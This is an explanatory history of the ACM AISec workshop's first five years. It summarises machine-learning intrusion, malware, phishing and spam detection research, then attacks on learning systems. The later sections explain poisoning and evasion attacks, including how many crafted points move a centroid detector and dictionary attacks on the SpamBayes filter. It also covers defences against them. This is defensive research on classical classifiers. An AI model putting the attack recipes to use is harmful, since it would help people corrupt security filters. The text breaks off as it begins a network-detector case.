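# AISec, the ACM Workshop on Artificial Intelligence and Security: its founding and first five years, 2008 to 2012

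## What was AISec, and why was it founded in 2008?

AISec is a one-day research workshop on artificial intelligence and computer security, held every year alongside the ACM Conference on Computer and Communications Security (CCS). It first met on 27 October 2008 in Alexandria, Virginia. Dirk Balfanz and Jessica Staddon edited the proceedings, according to *1st AISecCCS 2008*, the meeting's entry in dblp, an online computer science bibliography. Both worked in industry. W2SP's *Workshop Call for Position Papers*, a notice for a web-security workshop that May, lists Balfanz at Google. The 2008 conference committee list from ACM SIGSAC, the group responsible for CCS, lists Staddon at the Palo Alto Research Center (PARC), a California laboratory founded by Xerox.

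The workshop's name varied at first. In May 2008, Cipher's *calls-for-papers and calendar* (2008), part of a newsletter for security researchers, listed it as the "Workshop on Artificial Intelligence for Security". The proceedings were titled "Workshop on AISec", according to the library record for ACM (2008). A year later the official name was "Workshop on Security and Artificial Intelligence", and dblp now lists the first meeting under that name too. The calendar's version best fits the founding idea, which was to use AI for security.

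CCS is the flagship annual conference of SIGSAC, the security group within the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), according to ACM SIGSAC's *About ACM CCS*. The 2008 conference was the fifteenth. A co-located workshop shares the conference's venue, week and much of its audience, but chooses its own papers. ACM SIGSAC's *Conference Program* lists AISec as one of five workshops held on the Monday, before the main conference from Tuesday to Thursday. All five ran in parallel from nine to five, so attendees had to choose between them. Among the other workshops, the one on digital rights management was in its eighth year and the one on privacy was in its seventh.

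The same programme suggests why someone might have wanted a separate meeting. The main conference had eighteen paper sessions, on subjects such as browser security, anonymity and applied cryptography, but none on machine learning. Only one paper had "machine learning" in its title. In it, Philippe Golle, also of PARC, used machine learning to break a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to tell people from programs. Other papers may have used machine learning without mentioning it in their titles, but a researcher with a paper on learning and security had no obvious session for it.

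### Learning from examples

Most of the AI at the first AISec was machine learning, in which a program works out a rule from examples instead of following one that a programmer wrote. To build a spam filter, for example, developers collect messages that people have already sorted into spam and legitimate mail; these messages are the training data. The program represents each message as numbers, such as how often each word occurs, and looks for a combination of those numbers that separates the two groups. The result is a classifier, which can sort messages that nobody has labelled.

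Signature matching, a long-established way of catching attacks, needs no learning. An analyst studies a known worm and picks out a sequence of bytes that always appears in it, and the detector searches traffic for that sequence. This is fast and makes few mistakes, but it misses attacks that no analyst has seen yet. An anomaly detector instead learns what normal activity looks like on a particular network and flags whatever departs from it. It may catch new attacks this way, but it may also flag harmless activity that is unusual, such as an accountant staying late once a year to close the books.

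A detector can let 99% of harmless traffic through and still be useless to the people who have to read its alarms. When attacks are rare, most alarms can be false positives, which are harmless items wrongly flagged. If a network carries a million harmless connections and ten attacks a day, a detector that catches every attack but wrongly flags 1% of the harmless connections produces 10,000 false positives, so only about one alarm in a thousand is real. With an error rate ten times lower, the staff would still face a hundred false alarms for every real one.

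### The argument of the founding call

The organisers posted their call for papers on 3 March 2008, nearly eight months before the meeting, and it survives in Cipher's *Past Conferences and Journal Special Issues* (2008). They wrote that there was strong evidence that the abundance of information and communication brought "at least as many security and privacy benefits as costs". They acknowledged that people often blame this abundance for problems with identity and reputation, viruses and worms, phishing (tricking people into giving up passwords) and pharming (silently redirecting them to a fake site).

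They gave three examples. The first was using machine learning to detect network intrusions, where more traffic means more training data. The second was anonymous communication through crowds, in which people hide their messages among those of many others, so a bigger crowd gives each person more anonymity. The third was using data mining, the automatic search for patterns in large collections of data, to decide what to remove from a document before releasing it. This is difficult because a reader can combine an innocent-looking detail with public information to recover a redacted name. A program can search the same public information for such combinations before the document is released.

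The organisers wrote that all of these efforts had gained from recent advances in AI, which growth in the available data had often driven. The abundance of data that causes problems can therefore also help solve them, provided somebody can put it to use. The organisers saw a shortage of expertise on both sides. Security researchers needed to learn AI, which the organisers saw as the tools for managing all this information, and AI researchers needed to understand security and privacy problems. A workshop would let the two groups exchange ideas.

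These three examples are thin evidence for the claim about benefits and costs. They show that abundant data can help, but not that the help matches the harm, and the organisers gave no estimate of either. The crowd example also fits awkwardly, since hiding in a crowd depends on the number of people and needs little or no AI. But the practical conclusion doesn't depend on whether the benefits match the costs. Even someone who thought the information age a net loss for privacy could agree that intrusion detection would improve if the people who built detectors and the experts in machine learning knew more about each other's fields.

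The list of topics had fifteen entries. Seven concerned catching some kind of abuse: spam, fraud, botnets (networks of hijacked computers), intrusions, malware, insider threats and phishing. Two concerned privacy, namely data mining that protects the people in the data, and the detection and control of inferences like the blacked-out name. The rest were a mixed bag:

- the design and analysis of CAPTCHAs
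- AI approaches to trust and reputation
- machine learning to improve the user's experience
- "intelligent probing" for vulnerabilities, such as fuzzing, which means feeding a program odd inputs until it breaks
- security policies and access control that depend on a document's content
- methods for generating training and test sets

In their call, the organisers used "AISec" first as the name of a field and then as the name of a yearly event. They defined the field as "the new field of security and privacy solutions that leverage AI technologies". The listed topics did not include attacks on the learning systems themselves, such as a spammer tampering with a filter's training data or rewording a message until the filter let it through. Some topics did involve attacks, since analysing a CAPTCHA largely means trying to break it, and fuzzing is as useful to an intruder as to a tester. In those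 cases, though, AI was the tool and something else was the target. The organisers did include the usual note that topics were not limited to those listed. ACM SIGSAC's *Pre-Conference Workshops (Nov. 9, 2009)* announced the second meeting with a description that still referred to solutions that use AI.

### How new was it?

Neither Balfanz nor Staddon seems to have published an account of how the idea arose or why they acted in 2008, so the call is the best evidence of their motives. It does not mention any earlier meeting, and its phrase "new field" was an overstatement.

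Researchers had been working on the central example, intrusion detection, for two decades. In 1987 Dorothy Denning published a general model for recording what users and programs do on a computer, building a statistical profile of each one's normal behaviour, and treating a large departure from the profile as a sign of a break-in. The model didn't depend on a particular machine or weakness, which helps explain why so many later systems started from it. It lacked only the learning algorithms of later anomaly detection, and by the late 1990s researchers were training neural networks to recognise users from the commands they typed.

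Meetings on the subject weren't new either. When Chan and Lippmann (2006) introduced a special topic on machine learning for computer security in a machine-learning journal, they pointed to two edited books and to research workshops in 2003 and 2004. In March 2008, within days of the AISec call, the ARES security conference in Barcelona was due to host the *Workshop on Privacy and Security by means of Artificial Intelligence* (PSAI), which had a very similar purpose. It invited researchers in security, data privacy and AI to submit work that applied techniques such as neural networks and genetic algorithms to security and privacy.

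AISec's closest precursor was a workshop that Richard Lippmann and Pavel Laskov ran in December 2007 at NIPS, the leading conference on neural networks and machine learning. Their description of the workshop, *Machine Learning in Adversarial Environments for Computer Security*, started from a difficulty that the AISec call left out: "adversaries actively manipulate training data and vary attack techniques to defeat new systems." They wanted to compare security applications to see whether these shared problems, solutions or theory, and to find out whether machine learning could work well at all against an opponent. In the call for papers for a journal issue that followed, the editors asked more specifically how much effort an adversary needs to evade or subvert a learner, and how much accuracy a designer must give up for robustness.

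The NIPS organisers had also hoped to start a dialogue between security and machine-learning researchers, and Balfanz and Staddon's call proposed much the same thing a few months later. The idea was therefore not new with AISec, but the workshop moved the conversation to a security conference. The NIPS organisers were trying to interest machine-learning researchers in security, while the audience at CCS already cared about security but was unfamiliar with AI. That may also explain why the two calls differ in tone. A machine-learning audience presumably needed no persuading that learning was useful, so the NIPS organisers could go straight to the doubts, while a security audience might want to hear first what the tools were good for. This is a guess based on how the two calls read.

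### The first programme

The day had nine papers and two invited talks, which dblp lists in order. The first two papers were about systems that ordinary people use. Waseem Daher and Ran Canetti presented *POSH*, short for "puzzle only solvable by humans", a generalised form of CAPTCHA with security applications. Patrick Gage Kelley and colleagues followed with a method for learning security and privacy policies that leaves the user in control. People find it hard to write rules for who may see what. A program could infer the rules from their choices, but if it does so silently, they no longer control the decision.

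Two position papers followed, short pieces that argue for a view or set out problems. *Open problems in the security of learning*, by Marco Barreno and seven co-authors, brought the subject missing from the topic list into the workshop at its first meeting. In the other, Rachel Greenstadt and Jacob Beal wrote about "cognitive security" for personal devices. Greenstadt and Lorrie Cranor, one of Kelley's co-authors, both sat on the main conference's committee that year, so at least some of the speakers were established members of the host community.

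Chris Clifton of Purdue University gave the first invited talk, *Opportunities for private and secure machine learning*. He worked on privacy-preserving data mining, which tries to find useful patterns in data without exposing the people or organisations behind it. In a textbook example, several hospitals want to know their total number of patients with some disease, but none will reveal its own count. The first hospital adds a large random number to its count and passes on the sum. Each of the others adds its own count and passes on the new sum, until the first hospital gets it back, subtracts the random number and announces the total. The other hospitals see only a running sum masked by the random number, although the hospitals immediately before and after another can work out its count if they share what they saw. In an earlier abstract, *Is Privacy Still an Issue for Data Mining?*, Clifton,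 Jiang and colleagues recalled that there had been only about half a dozen papers on the subject five years before, and described the research since as substantial. They still saw privacy issues that affected data mining in practice. The title of the AISec talk suggests a similar message, with the emphasis on the work that remained.

The session after Clifton had a single paper, on reputation. Krishnendu Chatterjee, Luca de Alfaro and Ian Pye studied "content-driven" reputation, in which a contributor's standing depends on what happens to their contributions, such as whether later editors keep or delete them, rather than on ratings from other users. They wanted a robust version, meaning one that was hard to game. Here too, people try to fool an automated system, though the system is a scoring rule rather than a trained classifier.

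The second invited speaker was Carl Landwehr of the University of Maryland, with *Cyber security and artificial intelligence: from fixing the plumbing to smart water*. Landwehr had published an editorial under almost the same title in the September–October issue of the magazine *IEEE Security & Privacy*, and the talk very likely covered similar material. The editorial starts from Ray Kurzweil's prediction that machine intelligence will exceed human intelligence by 2040 or 2050. Landwehr (2008), in *Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence*, asked whether such machines would defend themselves better than the unsophisticated ones of the day, and whether attackers would use the same intelligence. The first question fit the scope of the founding call much better than the second.

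The remaining four papers dealt with network attacks and malicious software. One, on floods of traffic, was in a session before Landwehr's talk, and the other three, on malware, worms and anomaly detection, came after it. They made up the largest block of the day and came closest to the call's leading example. Spam, which headed the list of topics, appears in none of the nine titles, and neither do fraud, phishing or insider threats.

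## How did the early papers use machine learning to detect attacks and abuse?

*Automatic Feature Selection for Anomaly Detection* (Kloft, Brefeld and colleagues, 2008), the last paper of the first day, addressed how to choose the features, or properties of the traffic, that an anomaly detector measures. Researchers had tried packet headers, connection timings, byte counts and the fields of web requests. Kloft and colleagues observed that people usually chose among these by judgement or by trial and error, and that a poor choice produced a poor model of normal traffic. They proposed letting the learning algorithm choose the features.

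### The smallest sphere around normal traffic

Their method extends an existing one called support vector data description. A program turns each web request into a list of numbers, which makes the request a point in a space with many dimensions. If the features are good, normal requests lie close together. The algorithm finds a small sphere around them, and the detector raises an alarm for any new request that falls outside it. More exactly, the algorithm picks a centre c and a radius R that

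minimise R² + C Σξᵢ, subject to ‖φ(xᵢ) − c‖² ≤ R² + ξᵢ and ξᵢ ≥ 0 for every i.

Here xᵢ is one request from the training data, φ(xᵢ) is its list of numbers, and ‖φ(xᵢ) − c‖² is its squared distance from the centre. The slack ξᵢ allows a request to stay outside the sphere, but adds C times ξᵢ to the total. If R² is 4 and a request lies at a squared distance of 9, its slack is 5 and it adds 5C. With a large C, leaving requests outside adds so much that the sphere grows until it holds them all. With a very small C, the sphere can shrink towards a single point at the average of the data. Slack keeps a few strange requests from pushing the boundary outwards, which matters because recorded traffic may already contain attacks.

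Kloft and colleagues chose features by giving each set of features a weight. The weights can't be negative and must add up to one, so the squared distance from the centre becomes a weighted average of the squared distances under each set. If a typical request has a squared distance of 4 under set A and 1 under set B, equal weights give 2.5, while weights of ¼ and ¾ give 1.75. The algorithm shifts weight towards B because that makes the sphere smaller, and it calculates the weights together with the centre and the radius. Many weights end up at zero, which removes those features.

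Compactness is only a stand-in for usefulness, though. A feature with the same value in every request would give a perfectly tight sphere even if every attack had that value too. A set with smaller numerical values also looks tighter, so the designer has to put the sets on a comparable scale.

The test data came from Fraunhofer FIRST, a research institute in Berlin where three of the five authors worked. They drew 2,500 normal requests from two months of web traffic and added 30 instances of ten attacks, which they adjusted so that only the harmful part of each request distinguished it from normal traffic. They compared six sets of features. Four used 3-grams, which are runs of three bytes, so "login" contains "log", "ogi" and "gin". The other two used 16 hand-picked clues, such as unusual length, odd characters and suspicious words like "exec" and "root".

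Kloft and colleagues counted only the detection achieved at false-positive rates of 1% or lower. Averaged over 100 random splits of the data, the learned mixture beat each individual feature set when training data were scarce, except with two training requests. It remained among the best with up to 250 requests. The mixture combined several sets when it had little data, but with more it settled on the hand-picked features, which the researchers had called "somewhat eccentric".

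The experiment was small. Each test contained 15 attacks, and the software couldn't handle more than a few hundred training examples. The researchers also used another 15 attacks to choose the value of C, so the detector didn't learn from normal traffic alone.

### Asking an expert about a few cases

An operator could improve such a detector by telling it which odd requests were really attacks, but nobody has time to label all the traffic. *Active Learning for Network Intrusion Detection* (Görnitz, Kloft and colleagues, 2009) kept the sphere and added active learning, in which an expert labels only the cases that the program selects.

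The program combines two rules to choose which requests the expert should label. One favours requests near the surface of the sphere, where a small shift of the boundary would change the verdict. The other compares each request with its ten nearest neighbours, and favours those that have few close neighbours or lie near known attacks. Using only the boundary rule could delay the discovery of a new kind of attack, and using only the neighbour rule could waste the expert's time on requests too far from the boundary for a label to change anything. After the expert labels the requests, the program refits the sphere to keep those labelled normal inside and attacks outside. Using these labels makes the best sphere harder to find, because the search can now stop at a solution that is better than similar ones but not the best overall.

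The new data set had 145,069 connections from ten days at the same institute, and 27 kinds of attack. The labels made no significant difference in detecting ordinary attacks. The researchers then cloaked the attacks by adding common, harmless headers to each malicious request. The features recorded only which 3-grams occurred, so the extra text made an attack look more normal, and the plain sphere's score fell to 70%. With active learning, labelling 3% of the data was enough for almost perfect separation. Choosing cases at random required more labels, but Görnitz and colleagues gave two different figures, 5% and 30%.

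In the experiment behind their main result, the traffic arrived in batches and the expert labelled about ten cases per batch, or 1.5% of the data. The detector caught 96% of the cloaked attacks, while the plain sphere caught 64% at the same false-positive rate. They reported that rate as 0.0015%, which is too low for their test to have measured. Each test set had 1,250 normal connections, so one false alarm would be a rate of 0.08%, and one across all ten repetitions would be 0.008%. They may have meant the proportion 0.0015, or 0.15%, which is about two false alarms per test set.

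The expert's search was also unusually easy in the first experiments, because 34 of the 1,000 training examples were attacks. On most networks the share would be far smaller, and ten questions to the expert might not turn up any. The same four researchers later developed the work into a longer journal article (Görnitz, Kloft and colleagues, 2013) on anomaly detection that combines a few labels with a large amount of unlabelled data.

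### Malware as a picture

The main difficulty with malware was its volume. Symantec, an antivirus company, counted more than 286 million malicious programs in 2010. To find out whether a new sample belongs to a known family, analysts can run it on an isolated machine and watch what it does. At 30 seconds per sample, running Symantec's collection would have taken over 250 years of machine time, according to Nataraj, Yegneswaran and colleagues (2011) in *A Comparative Assessment of Malware Classification using Binary Texture Analysis and Dynamic Analysis*.

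They compared this approach with one that never runs the program. Every byte of a file is a number from 0 to 255, which can stand for a shade of grey. Their software laid the bytes out in rows to form a picture and shrank it to 64 by 64 pixels. It applied 20 filters that respond to patterns of different sizes and directions, and averaged each filter's response within each cell of a four-by-four grid, which gave 320 numbers per program. To classify a new sample, the software found the three known samples with the most similar numbers and chose the new sample's family by majority vote among them.

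For the comparison, the researchers ran each program three times on different virtual machines and recorded 651 yes-or-no facts, such as whether it dropped certain files or changed certain settings. They applied the same voting method to those facts. On 393 programs from six families, classifying by behaviour was 98% accurate and classifying by texture was 95% accurate. But extracting the behaviour took an average of four minutes per program, 4,000 times as long as the 60 milliseconds needed for the texture.

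This works even though malware authors often "pack" their programs, compressing or encrypting the code to hide it from inspection. Nataraj and colleagues found that packing changed the picture without erasing its structure. For example, some packers reuse a short encryption key, which leaves repeating patterns. Programs from different families still looked different after going through the same packer, and variants of one family still looked alike.

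Accuracy fell from almost 98% on 3,131 programs from 24 families to 73% on 63,002 programs from 531 families. Part of the drop came from strict scoring, which counted "Startpage" and "Startpage.DE" as different families. The smaller collections were also easier to classify than programs found in practice. For the collection of 393 programs, the researchers started with 2,140, removed those on which antivirus products disagreed, and then removed families with fewer than 20 samples.

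Antivirus labels were a problem in another collection too. An earlier team had treated 7,622 of its programs as harmless, but Microsoft's scanner flagged 3,393 of them as malicious. With all 7,622 excluded, texture analysis reached 86%. These figures measure how well the method sorts programs into families, not how well it tells malware from legitimate software. Nataraj and colleagues acknowledged that an attacker who knew about the method could design malware to defeat it. They recommended texture analysis as a fast complement to running programs. A year later, the workshop included a paper on combining the two kinds of evidence, Blake Anderson and colleagues' *Improving malware classification: bridging the static/dynamic gap* (listed in dblp's *5th AISec@CCS 2012*).

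### Phishing and the text of an address

A phishing site needs an address that looks trustworthy, which may begin with a bank's name and continue with the domain the criminal owns. Blum, Wardman and colleagues (2010), in *Lexical feature based phishing URL detection using online learning*, used lexical features of the address to detect phishing. Such features include the address's words, length and punctuation. A program can check them without opening the page, which is quick and avoids exposing anyone to it.

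In online learning, the program updates its rule after each example instead of training once on a fixed collection. A simple version keeps a weight for every word and flags an address if the weights of its words add up to more than zero. If "login" and "verify" both start at zero, a phishing address containing both words scores zero and gets through. When the correct label arrives, the program adds one to each weight. Later it flags a harmless address that contains "login" but not "verify". After receiving the correct label, it subtracts one from the weight of "login", which returns to zero, while "verify" stays at one.

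Online learning suits phishing because criminals keep changing their addresses. In 2009 Ma, Saul and colleagues tested it on malicious web addresses, using a steady supply of labelled examples from a large webmail provider. They argued that there was too much data to retrain on all of it efficiently, and that the telltale features changed continuously. Besides the text of each address, their program used information about the computer hosting the site, which takes extra time to look up. Le, Markopoulou and Faloutsos (2010) concluded that lexical features, which come from the text alone, were "sufficient for all practical purposes", and they chose an online algorithm that could tolerate some wrong labels.

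Criminals can evade this kind of detection because they write the addresses themselves. They can leave out "verify" once they learn that it raises suspicion, or put a phishing page on a hijacked legitimate site, where the domain looks innocent. Frequent updates help with new wording if correct labels arrive quickly, but they don't help when the text of a phishing address looks no different from that of a legitimate one.

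### Comment spam and entropy rate

Spam headed the workshop's topic list in 2008, but the first session called "Spam detection" seems to have come in 2012. No paper title from 2008 to 2010 mentions spam, and neither do the openings of the 2009 abstracts in ACM's *AISec '09* (2009). Rubinstein (2011) left it out of the topics in the foreword to *Proceedings of the 4th ACM Workshop on Security and Artificial Intelligence*. Görnitz and colleagues did mention hijacked computers that send spam, and researchers who studied attacks on machine learning often used spam filters as targets. The 2011 workshop also had work on identifying people hired online to abuse web services. Spam researchers had held their own conference on email and anti-spam since 2004, which may be why few of them came to AISec.

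The 2012 session had two papers, one about how email spammers behave over time and one about spam in website comments. The second, *Robust detection of comment spam using entropy rate* (Kantchelian, Ma and colleagues, 2012), used the entropy rate, a measure from information theory. The entropy rate of a sequence is the average uncertainty, in bits, about the next symbol when all the earlier ones are known.

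Entropy rate can distinguish machines that letter counts cannot. For example, three machines might each print A and B equally often in the long run. The first tosses a fair coin for each letter, so the next letter is always uncertain and the entropy rate is 1 bit per letter. The second prints ABABAB without end, so there is no uncertainty after the first letter and the rate is 0. The third repeats its previous letter nine times out of ten and switches otherwise, which gives a rate of about 0.47 bits per letter.

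When a program posts the same advertisement a hundred times, the last 99 comments contain almost nothing new, so the entropy rate is lower than for a hundred comments from different readers. A compression program can estimate this rate in practice, because predictable text shrinks more. Yan Zhou and Meador Inge had used data compression to detect malware at the first AISec. The measure doesn't need a list of forbidden words, so respelling the name of a drug won't help a spammer much.

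Repetition doesn't always distinguish spam from legitimate comments, however. Dozens of sincere readers may all write "Thanks, great post", and a spammer can pad each advertisement with random text. A spammer can also pay people to write comments, which need not be repetitive. *Effort-based Detection of Comment*, a 2015 poster, described typical comment spam as short and carefully written by humans, and noted that even experts had trouble telling some of it from legitimate comments.

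### When attacks are rare

Ma and colleagues reported accuracy of up to 99% on data with similar numbers of good and bad addresses. Attacks make up a much smaller share of network traffic, so false alarms can far outnumber real ones. If 100 of a network's 1,000,000 daily connections are attacks, a detector that catches 99% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of harmless connections raises about 10,100 alarms, of which only 99 are real.

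Catching the last attack would barely change this. To make half the alarms real, the designer would have to cut the false-positive rate to about 0.01%, a hundred times lower. The doubt about the figure from Görnitz and colleagues therefore matters. On this network, their detector would catch 96 attacks, but it would raise 15 false alarms if its false-positive rate were 0.0015% and 1,500 if the rate were 0.15%.

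Stefan Axelsson had explained this base-rate problem at CCS in 1999. In 2010 Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson made it part of a broader criticism, *Outside the Closed World*. They noted that researchers had published many papers on detecting intrusions with machine learning, yet operators hardly used such systems, even though machine learning was succeeding commercially in areas such as product recommendation and spam filtering. They argued that this was because machine learning is better at recognising more of what it has seen than at finding something new, and that several features of intrusion detection make this difficulty worse.

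- Errors are expensive. A bad book recommendation costs a shop almost nothing, but each false alarm takes an analyst's time and a missed attack can do serious damage.
- Good training data are scarce, partly because real traffic contains private information.
- Normal traffic varies enormously, even within one network.
- An unusual event isn't necessarily an attack, and an alarm that reports only a deviation leaves the analyst to work out what it means.
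- Sound evaluation is hard, since there are few realistic public data sets.

Sommer and Paxson advised researchers to pick a narrow, well-defined target and to understand why a detector works as well as how often, rather than abandon machine learning. By that standard, the phishing and malware papers at AISec had an advantage over general anomaly detection, because they looked for more examples of something already known. The sphere papers used real traffic, but from a single institute, so their results were weak evidence about other networks. Workshop participants had also noticed that changing traffic was a problem. dblp's *2nd AISec@CCS 2009* lists a paper by Angelos Stavrou and colleagues on why an anomaly sensor needs updating when its environment legitimately changes.

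One way to deal with differences between networks is to train the detector on the network it will protect. Symons and Beaver, of Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States, proposed this kind of "in-situ" training in *Nonparametric Semi-Supervised Learning for Network Intrusion Detection* (2012). "Semi-supervised" means that the program learns from a few labelled examples and many unlabelled ones. Their later patent with two colleagues, *In-Situ Trainable Intrusion Detection System* (2016), describes how to set up a system of this type. A device records traffic while a friendly team attacks the network. The team's notes identify those attacks, staff confirm that some connections are normal, and everything else stays unlabelled.

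The program then links similar events in a graph. It searches for a rule that fits the labels and gives linked events similar scores, so a label on one event influences the scores of similar events. Unlike an anomaly detector, it doesn't equate unusual with malicious. Symons and colleagues pointed out that "some malicious traffic is not abnormal" and that some harmless traffic is abnormal.

For the patent, they tested the system on 12 days of traffic containing 808,108 normal events and 398 attacks of kinds missing from its labelled examples. They trained it ten times, each time with about 3,000 unlabelled events and 100 labelled ones. Removing near-duplicates left fewer than 70 of the labelled events. The most precise run raised 178 false alarms, the fewest of the ten, and caught 397 of the attacks. The other nine runs caught all 398.

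That is a false-positive rate of 0.022%, and about seven alarms in ten were real. On the imaginary network above, where attacks are rarer, the same rate would produce some 220 false alarms for 100 real ones, which an analyst could probably handle. But the result came from one body of traffic, and from the run with the fewest false alarms out of ten, so it doesn't establish how well the system would work elsewhere. In-situ training also requires someone to stage the attacks, and to repeat the exercise when the network changes.

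Learned classifiers have since become common in malware detection, but they still often perform poorly on new families and when labels are inconsistent or unbalanced. Researchers still convert programs into images, and some now check whether the models have learned accidental patterns in the data instead of real family traits. Labels remain scarce in intrusion detection, and in 2025 researchers were still testing methods that learn from a few labelled connections and many unlabelled ones. Some of these methods select the most uncertain cases for labelling, much as Görnitz and colleagues did in 2009.

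## How did attacks on learning systems become a subject of the workshop?

A detector that keeps learning from live traffic also learns from whatever an attacker sends it. Barreno, Bartlett and colleagues (2008), from the University of California, Berkeley, raised this problem on the workshop's first day in *Open problems in the security of learning*. They wanted mathematical bounds on what an attacker can do to a learning system. They also wanted to know how much each kind of information or influence helps an attacker, since the success of an attack depends largely on what the attacker knows and can influence. They suggested where to look for learning techniques that would withstand attacks.

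### The work behind the position paper

The Berkeley group had laid the groundwork two years earlier in *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2006). They distinguished an intrusion, which targets a computer, from an attack, which targets the program meant to detect intrusions. They sorted attacks into types and proposed some defences, which they called speculative. An operator could test the detector on known intrusions after each round of training and treat an unusual number of misses as a sign of tampering. A designer could add randomness to the boundary between normal and suspicious traffic, which would make it harder for an attacker to push the boundary past a chosen point but would also cause more mistakes in ordinary use.

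The earliest theoretical work they knew of was by Michael Kearns and Ming Li, who published it in full in 1993. Kearns and Li proved that a learner can't in general keep its error rate below ε unless the attacker controls less than ε/(1 + ε) of the training data. For an error rate of 10%, the limit is about 9% of the data.

In 2004 Nilesh Dalvi and colleagues treated classification as a game in which the classifier's designer uses resources to measure each feature of a message and the spammer uses resources to change it. If both sides know everything about each other, the designer can work out the spammer's best disguise and adjust the classifier to catch it. The spammer may then respond to the adjusted classifier, and later researchers looked for equilibria, where neither side gains by changing its strategy alone.

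### How far can an attacker move a detector?

The programme of the second workshop opened with a paper on how to find such bounds. Laskov and Kloft (2009), in *A framework for quantitative security analysis of machine learning*, took only four pages to set out their method. A longer paper, Kloft and Laskov (2010), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, divided it into four steps:

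1. Specify the learner, the attacker's goal and what the attacker knows.
2. Specify the attacker's limits, such as the share of traffic under their control.
3. Find the best attack within those limits, by proof or by computer search.
4. Calculate how much that attack achieves, or prove an upper bound on it.

They wanted proofs because experiments show what happens on average, while security depends on what an opponent might do. They applied the method to a simpler relative of the sphere detector they had presented in 2008. The simpler detector takes the mean of n normal points as its centre, accepts any point within distance R of that centre, and keeps learning from the points it accepts.

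Suppose that n is 100 and an intruder wants to hide an attack that lies 4R from the centre. The detector will accept the attack once the centre has moved a distance D = 3R towards it. The intruder's best choice is to submit a harmless-looking training point just inside the boundary, on the line towards the attack, because the detector would reject the attack itself. Once the detector accepts the point and the centre moves a little, the intruder sends another from the new boundary.

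If the detector keeps all its data, the first such point is one of 101 and moves the centre by about R/101. The second moves it by about R/102, and each later point moves it less. After m points the centre has moved by about R ln(1 + m/n), so moving it by D takes about n(e^(D/R) − 1) points. With n = 100, a shift of one radius takes 172 points, two radii take 639, and three take roughly 1,900. The Berkeley researchers had already found this exponential growth in 2006, and Kloft and Laskov called the result "surprisingly optimistic".

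But it depends on the detector keeping all its data. As the data pile up, legitimate changes in traffic also have less and less effect, so the detector gradually stops adapting. If the detector instead keeps a fixed number of points, say 100, and each new point replaces an average old one, every step is R/100 and the intruder needs only 300 points. The number needed grows in proportion to the number kept, so if the detector kept 1,000 points, the intruder would need 3,000.

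Kloft and Laskov also tried replacing the old point nearest to the new one, which preserves variety in the data. In simulations the centre still moved steadily towards the attack. When the data had many dimensions, it moved even faster than under the averaging rule.

The calculation of 300 points assumes that no normal traffic arrives during the attack, that nobody notices anything odd, and that the intruder always knows exactly where the centre is and can produce real traffic that lands on any chosen point. Kloft and Laskov defended the assumption about the intruder's knowledge on the grounds that an eavesdropper on the same service sees nearly the same data as the detector. All these assumptions favour the intruder, so a real attack would probably need more than 300 points.

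The attack is much weaker when the training data also includes normal traffic, which keeps pulling the centre back. If the intruder supplies a share ν of the new data, the average shift cannot exceed ν/(1 − ν) radii, however long the attack lasts. With 10% of the data, the limit is about a ninth of a radius, and a shift of three radii would require 75%. This bound assumes that the detector keeps accepting all normal traffic, which becomes unrealistic as the centre moves away from that traffic. Kloft and Laskov later dropped that assumption and considered an operator who stops the learning when false alarms become too common. For an operator, limiting how much of the training data any outsider can supply is therefore more promising than changing which old points to discard.

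### Three questions about an attack

J. D. Tygar, one of the Berkeley researchers, gave a keynote on attacks on learning systems at the 2010 workshop. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Huang, Joseph and colleagues, 2011), an expanded version of the keynote, appeared as an invited paper in the next year's proceedings. It centers on a classification of attacks based on three questions.

*Influence* concerns whether the attacker can affect the training data. Researchers now usually call a causative attack, which does affect that data, poisoning. An exploratory attack probes the trained system or sends it carefully made inputs, without affecting training. The most familiar kind is evasion, such as rewording spam until it gets past the filter.

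*Security violation* describes the kind of harm an attack does. An integrity attack gets something harmful past the detector, while an availability attack causes so many errors that the system becomes unusable. A privacy attack extracts confidential information from the learner. The 2006 version covered only integrity and availability attacks.

*Specificity* is how narrowly the attacker aims. A targeted attack aims at one or a few items, such as a particular email, while an indiscriminate attack aims at a broad class, such as any spam. Huang and colleagues treated specificity as a spectrum.

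The first two questions together give six kinds of attack, each of which can be more or less targeted.

| | Integrity | Availability | Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Causative** | Train a network detector to accept a later attack | Teach a spam filter that ordinary words signal spam | Plant training records that help expose other people's |
| **Exploratory** | Reword spam until it gets through | Send junk that sets off endless false alarms | Query a classifier to infer what its training data contained |

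The Berkeley group also used the classification to come up with ideas for attacks. Spammers already practised exploratory integrity attacks, and researchers had studied those in detail. The group chose a different category and tried a causative availability attack on SpamBayes, a free spam filter.

### Poisoning a spam filter

SpamBayes gives every word a score based on how often it has appeared in spam and in legitimate mail. It combines the scores of a message's words to label the message as spam, legitimate or unsure. In a dictionary attack, the attacker sends emails that contain a huge number of ordinary words. The user correctly marks them as spam, the filter trains on them, and the scores of all those words rise. Legitimate mail then starts to look like spam. A user who keeps losing legitimate mail may turn the filter off, which lets the spammer's advertisements through.

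Rare words make this possible. Suppose that a word has appeared in three legitimate messages and no spam. After 100 attack emails containing it, 100 of its 103 appearances are in spam. The same emails would barely affect a word that has appeared in 3,000 legitimate messages. A given rare word is unlikely to appear in the next email, but most emails contain several rare words, so an attacker who poisons all rare words does a lot of damage.

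The group tested dictionary attacks on a training set of 10,000 messages, half of them spam. One version used a spelling checker's word list, and others used words common in Usenet discussion groups. When the group first published the attack in 2008, it reported that controlling 1% of the training messages was enough to make the filter useless. In a focused attack, the attacker tried to block one expected email, such as a competitor's order, by including words likely to appear in it. The attacker in these tests had a 50% chance of guessing each word of that email. Huang and colleagues reported that both attacks were highly effective with little contamination of the training set.

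Their defence, Reject On Negative Impact, trains the filter with and without each new message and compares the two versions on a quiz set of emails with known labels. If a message causes many more errors, the defender discards it. This caught every dictionary attack email but made the filter less accurate on legitimate mail. With 1,000 training messages, screening raised the share of legitimate mail that the filter failed to recognise from 2% to 5%, which Huang and colleagues considered a minor effect. It also raised the share of spam classified correctly from 80% to 87%. The defence should work less well against a focused attack, because that attack affects how the filter classifies a future email, which is unlikely to resemble anything in the quiz set.

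### Poisoning a network detector

The second case study used a detector for Abilene, a research network in the United States. Each data point was the volume of traffic on the network's 54 links during one period. The detector used principal component analysis, which finds the few patterns that account for most of the variation in the data. It raised an alarm when too much of the traffic didn't fit those patterns.

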